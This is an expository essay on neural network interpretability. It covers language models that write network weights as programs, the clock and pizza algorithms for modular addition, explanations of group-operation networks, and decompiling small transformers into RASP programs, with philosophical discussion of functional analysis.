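The network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the side walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks.

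A simplified version of the game, in which the ball moves one column sideways for each row it falls, shows why the direction matters. A ball in column 8 of 10 with four rows to go passes through columns 9, 10, 9 and 8 if it is moving right, but ends up in column 4 if it is moving left. Since every cell of the grid has its own weight, whoever writes the network can work out both landing columns for each cell in advance and put them into the weights, so the network never has to follow the ball's path.

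Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units work like switches. With a weight of 500, a paddle one column too far to the left would produce a signal of 500, and a paddle in the right place would produce 0. By contrast, a PPO network trained on the same game has hardly any zeros, and its weights have a typical size of 0.08.

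### Translating the network back into code

Goworek's team then asked two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate the Breakout network into Python. Each worked separately with the weights and the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights with code, but they were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

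The models derived their programs from the weights and agreed with each other about what the six units do. Their account also matched the design notes that Astra had supplied with the network. This agreement is evidence of how the network works, which identical moves alone would not show. Even when the researchers told them nothing about the game, the models produced matching programs and worked out that the inputs form a ten-by-ten grid.

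Parnas warned that a program's machine code might not preserve its author's modules. Here the weights did preserve the author's subfunctions, and two readers found the same ones. Networks written this way that play badly were just as easy to translate into programs. The programs derived from networks that scored 14 points and 1 point reproduced the networks' mistakes in every state tested.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, pointed out that the original experiments did not compare the networks with the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison. Astra's Python program for Breakout scored 696, while its networks averaged 457. Claude Opus 5, released two months before Astra, wrote a program that scored 580 and a network that scored 31. Models could therefore write a good strategy as code before they could write one as weights. Several can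 now do both. On six tasks in Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi's *WeightBench* (2026) that involve writing a network from scratch, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.863 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.829, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only 0.369.

### Games that no model had seen

Breakout is a famous game, so Astra may have read many descriptions of how to play it. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) instead used 20 families of unpublished puzzle games. Nine language models received each game's source code without some of its levels and had to produce a network that could play the missing levels.

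When the models had to fill in the weights of a fixed network with about 57,000 parameters, the best model, Astra, succeeded in 56% of its attempts at the missing levels. The four strongest models did better when they could also design the network, succeeding in 68% to 90% of attempts. Their Python programs succeeded in 97% to 100%.

Lehmann calls the networks that the models designed "programs in network form". On average, 93% of their parameters are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. Many units compute simple logic. For instance, if a and b are each 0 or 1, the product ab is 1 only when both are 1, so multiplication computes "and". The networks are also brittle, as programs often are. In the fixed design, random changes of about a ten-millionth of the weights' typical size cut the success rate of 18 written networks from 51% to 31%, mostly by disturbing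 the exact zeros.

A model's network succeeded in at least half of the attempts at a game only when the same model's first Python program did too. This fits the idea that the model works out a program and then translates it, but Lehmann notes that any format harder than Python could produce the same pattern. The experiment's rules also forbade fitting the weights to examples or searching for good ones, which left the model little choice but to write something like a program.

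Better evidence comes from interventions. In five of the strongest written networks, Lehmann chose components whose purpose the writing model had described, recorded what disabling them should do, and then disabled them. Of the 17 predictions, 14 were correct. One network had a part that the writing model called a flood fill, a procedure that spreads outwards from a starting cell to find everything connected to it. Disabling that part reduced the network's success rate from 97% to zero.

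### Recognising handwritten digits

People recognise a handwritten 9 at a glance, but nobody can give a complete set of steps for doing it. To see how well weight writing works on such a task, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that labels handwritten digits. The network had the same two hidden layers as the Breakout network and one input for each of the 784 pixels in an image. Astra had no access to the images.

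The three networks Astra wrote were right 49.6% of the time on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Astra had divided the task into subfunctions. The first layer detects loops, bars and other patches of ink, and the second compares these with several imagined versions of each digit. This approach worked fairly well for 0s and 1s, but the networks recognised only about a fifth of the 9s. A network of the same design reached 96.7% accuracy after training on 60,000 images.

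A very simple method of digit recognition, which averages the images of each digit and then picks the average closest to a new image, was right 82.0% of the time. It has an obvious functional analysis, with ten comparisons and a choice of the best match. Astra could easily have stated that analysis, but it lacked the ten average images, which consist of 7,840 numbers that one can get only from examples of people's handwriting. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that digit recognition is half program and half something else.

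An experiment by Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, supports this reading. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the 5,994 weights of a different kind of digit network and was not allowed to fit them automatically. After each attempt, it learned how often the network had confused each digit with each other digit on 10,000 training images, and it could then rewrite the weights. The first attempt in the best run was about 71% accurate. After 50 attempts, the three runs scored 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on new images.

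Fable began with line detectors and hand-drawn templates, and in two of the runs it added detectors for loops and corners. It used nearly half of its attempts to take measurements, and later used the results to rebuild the part that chooses the digit. We can still say what the parts of the finished network are for, because weighing the evidence for each digit is a clear subfunction. But the exact weight of each piece of evidence comes from the data, and a programmer could not have given any further reason for it in advance. Fable's network and Astra's differ in design as well as in feedback, so the results do not show how much the feedback contributed.

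The same division appears on a larger scale in Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra succeeded 85 times out of 85 when it had to construct a network from a specification that defined what was correct, and 19 times out of 41 when the network had to perform well on real data that Astra had not seen. The second figure depends on how hard the tasks were, and the researchers made some harder on purpose to find out where Astra would fail.

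Language is even harder to specify fully. In Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, a language model wrote a program that fills large tables with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text. The tables make up 97% of the finished model's stored data, so in a sense most of the model comes from a program. But the program only specifies how to collect the statistics. Training still had to set the 103 million parameters of the network that uses the tables, and nobody has stated what subfunctions that network contains.

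### Analysis before and after the network

In Parnas's and Wirth's examples, programmers decide on the subtasks before they write the code. In *Connectionism, Competence, and Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Andy Clark argued that work on neural networks reverses this order. Traditional cognitive science starts with what he calls a competence model, an abstract description of how a problem can be solved, and then looks for a process that carries it out. Researchers who train a network have a working system first and then have to look for the abstract description.

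A competence model, in Clark's sense, can describe a solution in some detail but leaves out the particulars of any one algorithm, so different algorithms can fit the same model. For example, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote Breakout networks that follow similar plans with different wiring. The description "predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there" fits both.

The networks written from programs show that the reversal results from training. Tracr's transformers and Astra's Breakout player are neural networks, yet their analysis came before their weights, as it comes before the code in ordinary programming. Fable's digit networks are a mixed case, because the model that wrote them started with a plan and then revised it many times based on how the networks performed.

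Clark's point also helps explain why the Breakout network was so easy to translate. Another model had just written the network from a short description, so the translators were looking for something that certainly existed. With a trained network, nobody can be sure beforehand that such a description exists.

Language models have so far had less success in reading trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and showed Astra the weights. In one game, the player hits moles that pop up from nine holes. Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but did not find out which action hits a mole. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small trained networks that classify images. Opus 5.5 made accurate calculations about the first and last layers but seemed to base its interpretation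 on datasets it already knew. It mistook a network trained on satellite photographs for one trained on pictures of animals. Neither test is a fair comparison with the Breakout translation, since the models could not use Python, and Ahmed's networks were about six times as large.

Models get better results when they have more tools. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra Python and a limited number of trial runs on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. Astra traced the fault to a pattern that two layers add to the shared lists, and removed it by changing 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. As Maier points out, the change removes an obstacle and adds no mathematical ability. Astra found one harmful part of a trained network but did not explain how the rest does mathematics. In Sharifi-Zarchi and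 Bahmani's tests, which also allowed Python, Astra often succeeded with trained networks, but they accounted for 241 of its 243 failures.

A written network also does not show what training would produce. Lehmann took the networks that Astra had designed for the puzzle games, replaced their weights with random ones and trained them. The trained networks succeeded in 1% of attempts at the missing levels, compared with 89% with Astra's weights. Lehmann also cites earlier work on the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid. A very small network can run it exactly, but networks of that size rarely learn to.

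A trained network that does a task well may still do it differently from a written one. When its training included the levels withheld from the others, Lehmann's fixed network learned the puzzle games and solved 90% of attempts, compared with 56% for Astra's written weights. But after Lehmann swapped the colours in the games, the trained network solved only 26%, while the written ones did as well as before. In the first layer of the written networks, most of the parts that respond to colour treat many colours alike, whereas the trained networks have a different set of weights for every colour. Better training data might have narrowed the gap, since Astra had been told to expect new visual variants and the trained network had not been trained on the swapped colours.

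## A trained network that does modular addition

Researchers can explain some networks trained on small tasks almost completely. The best-known example is a network that adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed prime, p. If p is 7, the output for 5 and 4 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

To add a and b modulo p, a programmer would add the numbers and subtract p if the result is p or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a trained transformer used trigonometry instead. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and a feed-forward network of 512 units. They set p to 113, so the transformer took a and b as input and scored each possible answer from 0 to 112. The answer with the highest score counted as its output. They trained it on 30% of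 the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

### Adding by rotation

The algorithm places every number on a circle. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the point at angle wa, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Increasing a by p adds k complete turns and leads back to the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder. The network then has to add two angles, which it can do with the standard identities:

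cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a candidate answer c, it turns back by the angle wc:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only for the correct c. The network computes this cosine at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

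Take 5 + 4 with p = 7 and k = 1, so that each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is about −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point for 2 is also (−0.22, 0.97), so 2 gets a score of 1. These are the scores for every candidate at two frequencies:

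| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but the second increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more when p is 113, because at any single frequency some wrong answers score 0.998. An answer that is off by 8, for instance, scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. Nanda's network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

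### The evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Any list of 113 numbers is a sum of waves at up to 56 frequencies, plus a constant. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the list contains. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the table of weights that turns each input number into activations. The table contained only six frequencies, whereas a table without any pattern would contain all 56. The later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

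The weights from the 512 units to the 113 scores were just as orderly, reducing to ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over. If the network follows the algorithm, the combination of units that feeds each pattern should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). These formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the ten combinations. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the roughly 1.4 million (113³) final scores.

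For 433 of the 512 units, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in their activations. These units fall into five groups, one for each frequency, and each group affected the scores only through the sine and cosine of its frequency. Although nobody designed it that way, this part of the network is nearly decomposable in Simon's terms, since the groups hardly interact until the network adds their scores.

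The researchers then changed the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network assigns a higher probability to the right answer. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of units | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten combinations and keep the rest | 5.27 |
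| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |

These ablations are much more informative than those on the microprocessor, because they tested predictions, based on the analysis, about which changes would be harmful. Removing the activity that the network uses, according to the analysis, makes it perform worse than guessing, and removing almost all the rest makes it perform slightly better. The leftover activity therefore seems to be noise, at least for this task. The translation from activations to sines and cosines is also too simple to do the addition by itself, so the triviality theorem is less of a worry here.

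The analysis also helped explain a delay in training called grokking. The network soon got all its training pairs right but failed on most others until about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda's team looked for the five frequencies in earlier versions of the network and found that the trigonometric method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. The sudden improvement came later, while training was removing the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism.

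Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies a network uses to its random starting weights.

### Clocks and pizzas

The angle-addition identities require multiplication. Attention heads can multiply because they scale the information they move by weights that depend on the input. To find out what a network would do without this ability, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a standard one-layer transformer with p = 59 and another whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. Both learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. The researchers concluded that the standard network used Nanda's algorithm, which they called the clock, and that the other used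 a new one, which they called the pizza.

The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the points for a and b, which takes no multiplication. The midpoint lies in the direction w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Doubling the angle gives w(a + b) in either case. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ordinary units can together compute an absolute value, as they do in the hand-built four-input network. The algorithm gets its name because the midpoints are spread over the inside of the circle, where each answer has its own pair of opposite slices.

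The method works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is an odd prime, but some come close, and their midpoints are near the centre. The score at each frequency therefore includes an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

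This lets us tell the algorithms apart even when they give the same answers. With p = 7 and the two frequencies used above, the clock's total for the right answer is 2 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3. The pizza's total is 1.52 for 5 + 4 and 1.12 for 6 + 3.

When Zhong's team reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, so the circles make up for one another's weak spots. The team also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Most of those with little attention resembled the pizza algorithm, and most of those with more resembled the clock algorithm. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of attention.

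Even on this simple task, many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had number representations close enough to circles to count as circular, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The threshold was strict, but Zhong and colleagues also found numbers arranged along lines and more complicated curves, and left these networks for later study.

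### Whether trained networks really use the clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the two kinds of network hardly differ. They grouped the feed-forward units by frequency and examined the sums that each group receives, before the units discard negative values. The 3,481 possible pairs of inputs filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. If attention had already added the angles, the pairs would have lain on a circle, with one point for each answer. Even the clock network that Zhong's team had published produced a disc, and two coordinates captured over 99% of the variation there. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed a similar pattern, and Moisescu-Pareja's team concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

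Their own results allow for some difference between the standard networks and those with fixed attention. One of Zhong's tests, which compares how strongly the scores depend on each of the two inputs, still separated many of the standard networks from the fixed-attention ones. A few units in the standard networks also received terms of the kind that multiplication produces. Attention seems to do a little of the multiplication and the feed-forward layer most of it. This is compatible with the account by Nanda and colleagues, who attributed the multiplication to both.

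*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong's team had confirmed the angle doubling only by listing the feed-forward layer's outputs for every input. They had identified a subfunction without analysing how the layer computes it. The 2024 paper analyses this computation by treating the layer's units as terms in a sum that approximates an integral.

### A common description

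By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders on division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder on division by 91. If they are 3 and 10, for example, the remainder on division by 91 must be 10. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, think that networks do something similar even when p is prime and has no such factors. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around a circle, and a unit responds to a run of neighbours in that order. The network finds the answer by combining these overlapping groups. In the table for 5 + 4, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at the first frequency and 2, 5 and 6 at the second, so only 2 is in both groups.

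The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. The researchers confirmed this in several designs, including networks with more than one layer. They compared clocks and pizzas to versions of one search algorithm that store data differently.

The common description is useful because it covers networks that looked unrelated. But it includes little detail about how a network combines a with b, which is the step where the clock and the pizza differ. Explaining why a pizza network is less confident about 6 + 3 than about 5 + 4 still requires the more detailed account.

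### Networks that combine shuffles

A similar dispute arose over a larger family of tasks. In mathematics, a group is a set of elements that can be combined and undone according to certain rules. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under modular addition, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks learn to combine the elements of any group by a generalised version of Nanda's algorithm. In this algorithm, the network represents each element by a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and scores each candidate answer by how well it matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations.

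Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same shuffling task and came to a different conclusion. They found that almost every unit took only a few distinct values, depending on where a shuffle sends certain cards. For example, one unit helps test whether the card that starts in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the unit, depending on which of the five places it sends that card to. The second shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of those places it moves a card from to fill place 1. The two contributions cancel only if the places match. Another unit with the signs reversed detects the mismatches that give a negative sum. With 25 such tests, one for each combination of starting and final place, the network can identify the combined shuffle without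 multiplying any matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts left out part of the structure. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, much as the shuffles rearrange the cards, so the same units can show both patterns.

They tested their explanation by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. Their program ran three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, whereas the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

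Researchers still prefer different vocabularies. McCracken's team expects a generalised version of Stander's account to cover all groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses matrix representations as a common language. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends this approach to some modular multiplication that does not form a group.

### Disagreements about the network and about its description

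Some of these disagreements are about what happens in the network, such as whether the points entering the feed-forward layer form a circle or a disc, and whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b. Experiments can settle these questions, and the evidence now suggests that the pure clock is rare, if it occurs at all.

Whether clocks and pizzas are two algorithms or one depends on what one wants to explain. Two researchers could agree about every activation in a network and still disagree, because one counts the way the network combines its inputs as part of the algorithm and the other regards it as an implementation detail. Wirth faced the same choice when he decided that his queens program and Dijkstra's version of it were the same algorithm.

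The dispute about shuffles involved both kinds of disagreement. The matrix and card-position accounts partly described the same units in different terms, but the attempts at proofs showed that each account had also left out facts about the network.

A poor choice of description can also hide a pattern. Writing each number from 1 to 6 as a power of 3 turns multiplication modulo 7 into addition of the exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), an earlier study of trained transformers had reported that they use "all frequencies" for multiplication, with no clear pattern. The paper uses the exponents, which mathematicians call discrete logarithms, to extend the analysis of addition to multiplication.

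### What kind of explanation this is

The account of Nanda's network is a functional analysis in Cummins' sense. Its subfunctions are looking up sines and cosines, adding angles and scoring candidate answers. The researchers identified the weights and units that carry out most of this computation.

The analysis does well on two of Cummins' three measures. Rotating points around a circle is very different in kind from adding whole numbers. The subfunctions are also simpler than the task, at least once the analysis reaches weighted sums and absolute values; a person would find multiplying cosines harder than adding 5 and 4. The analysis does less well on the third measure, organisation. Each frequency goes through the same short series of steps and the network adds the results, which is much simpler than the nested loops of the queens program. Dividing the network into five frequencies explains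 little by itself, since each one is a weaker version of the whole adder. Most of the explanation comes from the steps within a frequency.

But a list of these steps does not show why they produce the right answer. To see why, one has to recognise the formulas as the identities for adding angles. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), Frances Egan, one of the philosophers in the dispute over mechanisms, describes a kind of explanation that relies on such recognition. In a function-theoretic explanation, a researcher proposes that a system computes a mathematical function we already understand, and shows how computing it gives the system its capacity in its normal surroundings. Egan distinguishes this from Cummins' functional analysis but notes that a functional analysis may use it.

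One of Egan's examples is our ability to hold our eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness. According to a model by Sebastian Seung, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about the speed of eye movements and integrates them, or adds them up, to keep track of the eyes' position. In the model, the state of the whole network corresponds to that position, and no single unit or group of units within it does. Some mechanists hold that a model explains only if its variables correspond to parts of the system, and this one seems to fail that test. Egan thinks it explains how the eyes stay still anyway, because we understand integration independently of any brain.

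One objection is that this only redescribes the behaviour, as Kepler's laws describe the motion of the planets. Egan answers that the planets do not compute Kepler's laws, whereas according to the model, the brain produces the behaviour by integrating. This answer seems right, but it makes the explanation depend on whether the system actually computes the function. Egan accepts that a full explanation also needs the algorithm and its implementation.

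Saying that the whole network computes addition modulo 113 explains almost nothing, because the researchers trained it to do that. Function-theoretic explanation is more useful when applied to the network's parts. Before anyone recognised the sines and cosines, the weights were just unexplained numbers. Once Nanda's team saw that groups of units computed cos(w(a + b)), a familiar theorem showed why the rest of the calculation works for every pair of inputs. Functional analysis then lays out the network's steps in order, and the ablations show that the network relies on them.

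The clock and pizza algorithms compute nearly the same trigonometric function by different steps, so one function-theoretic account fits both, but each needs its own functional analysis. The function-theoretic account also applies more easily to other systems, including language models, some of which represent numbers partly by sines and cosines.

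## Small trained transformers turned back into programs

Nanda's team had to recognise the trigonometry in their network themselves. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated much of this kind of work in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their method takes an ordinary trained transformer and produces a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, the language that Tracr compiles into transformers. Programmers call this decompiling because it recovers readable code from something written for a machine.

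### Short programs and longer inputs

The researchers had a reason to expect short programs in some networks. Earlier research suggested that transformers trained on short inputs usually keep working on longer ones if a short RASP program for the task exists. The best-studied version of this idea uses C-RASP, a dialect whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), theorists have proved a guarantee of this kind for an idealised learner, and experiments with real transformers mostly agree with it. For example, in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers were trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. They stayed accurate on the languages that C-RASP can describe and got worse with length on the others.

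But even if a program exists for a task, a network trained on the task may not run it. To find out, Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one to four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as having correctly nested brackets. For the languages, the network had to give the symbols that could come next at each point in a string. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens and the test inputs up to 150. A network counted as generalising if it got at least 90% of the longest test inputs right.

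### An exact translation

The first step rewrites the whole transformer as a program. At each position, a transformer starts with a list of numbers that is the sum of two lists, t for the token and p for its position. An attention head decides how much position i should read from position j by multiplying the lists at the two positions. Leaving out the weights, this gives four separate products:

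(tᵢ + pᵢ) · (tⱼ + pⱼ) = tᵢ·tⱼ + tᵢ·pⱼ + pᵢ·tⱼ + pᵢ·pⱼ

Each product becomes a line of the program. The first line describes how strongly one token attends to another regardless of their positions, and the last describes how strongly one position attends to another regardless of the tokens there. The head then moves information about both tokens and positions. This creates two new variables, which the next layer also has to treat separately. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program.

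Layer normalisation gets in the way of this separation. Before a component uses a list x, the transformer subtracts the list's mean m and divides by its spread s:

(x − m)/s × γ + β

γ and β are trained weights. The spread depends on everything in the list, so changing one variable alters the effect of all the others. The researchers therefore assume that a constant can replace γ/s without noticeably changing what the network does. Under this assumption, they prove that the program gives the same output as the transformer on every input. They have to find suitable constants by training, and all their failures to decompile a network happened at this stage.

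The translation grows very quickly with the number of layers. One network, which identifies the most frequent letter in a string, has four layers with four heads each, and its translation has 16,201,616 lines. The number of variables starts at 2 and grows tenfold in each layer, reaching 2,000 at the start of the last. Each of that layer's four heads compares each variable with all 2,000, which takes 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines. The published figure includes a later, approximate step that splits each feed-forward network into one for each of its inputs. By the researchers' formula, the exact translation has 331,700 lines.

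### From sixteen million lines to three

The second step removes what the network doesn't need. The researchers give each connection a gate, an adjustable number that can fade the connection out and replace it with a constant. They then train the gates to keep as few connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original ones. This amounts to a very large number of ablations at once. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune the connections between whole components and expand only those that remain.

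Next, they try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations from a library, such as "the position just before this one" or "keep only the largest entry". When no library operation fits, they simplify and round the numbers where possible, and a person has to interpret the result. In the published programs, only 34% of the operations that select where to read and 19% of the feed-forward operations came from the library, so people still did a fair amount of the interpretation.

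Decompilation counts as successful if the pruned program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program gives the same answer as the network, including any mistakes, at every position where the network was trained to answer. Inserting library operations then sometimes lowers this percentage. One published program for counting from one number to another matches its network on only 86% of inputs.

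The program for finding the most frequent letter shrank from 16,201,616 lines to 3. The first line averages all the tokens so far, which gives each letter's share of the string. The second uses the shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. For the string "obro", the letter o has the largest share, so the program predicts o. A one-layer network trained on the same task, whose translation had 56 lines, produced an equivalent program.

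The exact translation and the short program both describe the four-layer network correctly, or nearly so, but only the short one explains much. Cummins' three measures do not fully capture this difference, because the long program does better on all of them. Each of its lines is much simpler than finding the most frequent letter and quite different in kind, and the lines are organised elaborately. The short program works out each letter's share and chooses the largest, which is not very far from the original task.

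His definition of a function does better, because it counts only what an adequate explanation has to cite. The pruning showed that constants could replace almost every line of the long program with little effect on the answers, so almost none of the lines have a function in finding the most frequent letter. As Creel describes, a reader of the long program could follow every step without seeing how the steps produce the result. The three measures seem to work only for analyses that already leave out what makes no difference to the result.

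### A program that copies

A program for copying a list of numbers without repeats shows more organisation. The network reads a start marker, the list and a separator, and then has to write out the list again, followed by an end marker. In plain words, the program is:

```
1. s1 = select the position just before this one
2. a1 = the token at the position selected by s1
3. s2 = select positions where a1 equals the current token
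4. a2 = the token at the position selected by s2
5. give a high score to a2
6. give a small constant score to the end marker
7. output the token with the highest score
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written the first 14 of its copy:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |
| a1 (token before) | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |

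Lines 1 and 2 fill in the bottom row. At position 7, the current token is 14, and line 3 finds the 14 in the bottom row at position 3. Line 4 fetches the token there, which is 23, and the network writes 23. At the next step the current token is 23, which leads to position 4 and the number 6. After the second 9, the program finds only the separator, so no number gets a high score, and the constant in line 6 gives the end marker the highest score. A special rule in line 3 starts the copy by making the separator lead to the first number.

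The program also shows why the numbers must not repeat. If the list were 14, 23, 14, 6, line 3 would find two places where the previous token was 14, and line 4 would mix 23 with 6. The researchers also trained networks to copy strings of only two symbols, where repeats are unavoidable, and even the best network got none of the longest inputs right.

When numbers may repeat but no pair of neighbours does, a network can match on the last two tokens instead. Huang and colleagues decompiled one such network at two points in its training. The earlier version matched the two tokens separately and added the results. The later version first combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable and matched on that. Both were over 99% accurate on the longest inputs. Unlike Parnas' two designs, which might become identical machine code, these two programs describe a real change in the network.

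### Brackets and sorting

Another network learned to follow brackets nested up to four deep. Whether another opening bracket is allowed depends on the current depth, which is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. But averaging over the tokens gives only the proportion of each kind of bracket, and the same proportion is a larger number of brackets in a longer string.

The program solves this with the start marker, which occurs exactly once in every string. With the start marker, "((()" has five tokens. Opening brackets make up 3/5 of them, closing brackets 1/5 and the start marker 1/5. The difference between the brackets is 2/5, or twice the start marker's share, so the depth is two. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the difference is less than four times the start marker's share. Decompilation can reveal methods like this one, which a programmer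 who had an ordinary counter would have no reason to think of.

The sorting program extracted from the trained network picks the smallest number larger than the one it has just written, so with 10, 15, 4 and 9 in the list, it follows 9 with 10. The program compiled with Tracr sorts by counting instead. The two methods probably differ partly because the trained network writes the sorted list one number at a time, whereas Tracr's transformer produces all the positions together.

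### Which networks became programs

For each task, the researchers kept the network that generalised best:

| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a generalising network were copying with repeats, adding binary numbers, and telling whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The pattern also held between networks trained on the same task. A two-layer network trained to reverse lists got none of the longest inputs right, and the method could not decompile it. A four-layer network got 99.6% of them right, and the method turned it into a nine-line program.

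Some of the nine successes with formal languages are less impressive. For the language that allows any number of 1s and nothing else, the program is a single constant. Two more programs only look up which symbols may follow the current one. But one of the three languages listed as not generalising came close, with 88.3% on the longest inputs.

When Huang and colleagues repeated the training from different random weights, ten times for each of eight tasks, the link between generalising and having an extractable program was weaker. The two still clearly went together, but neither guaranteed the other. All ten networks for copying with unique pairs generalised, but only seven could be turned into programs. For a task with three interleaved strings, none of the ten generalised, yet two could be turned into programs.

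### No short program, or one the method missed

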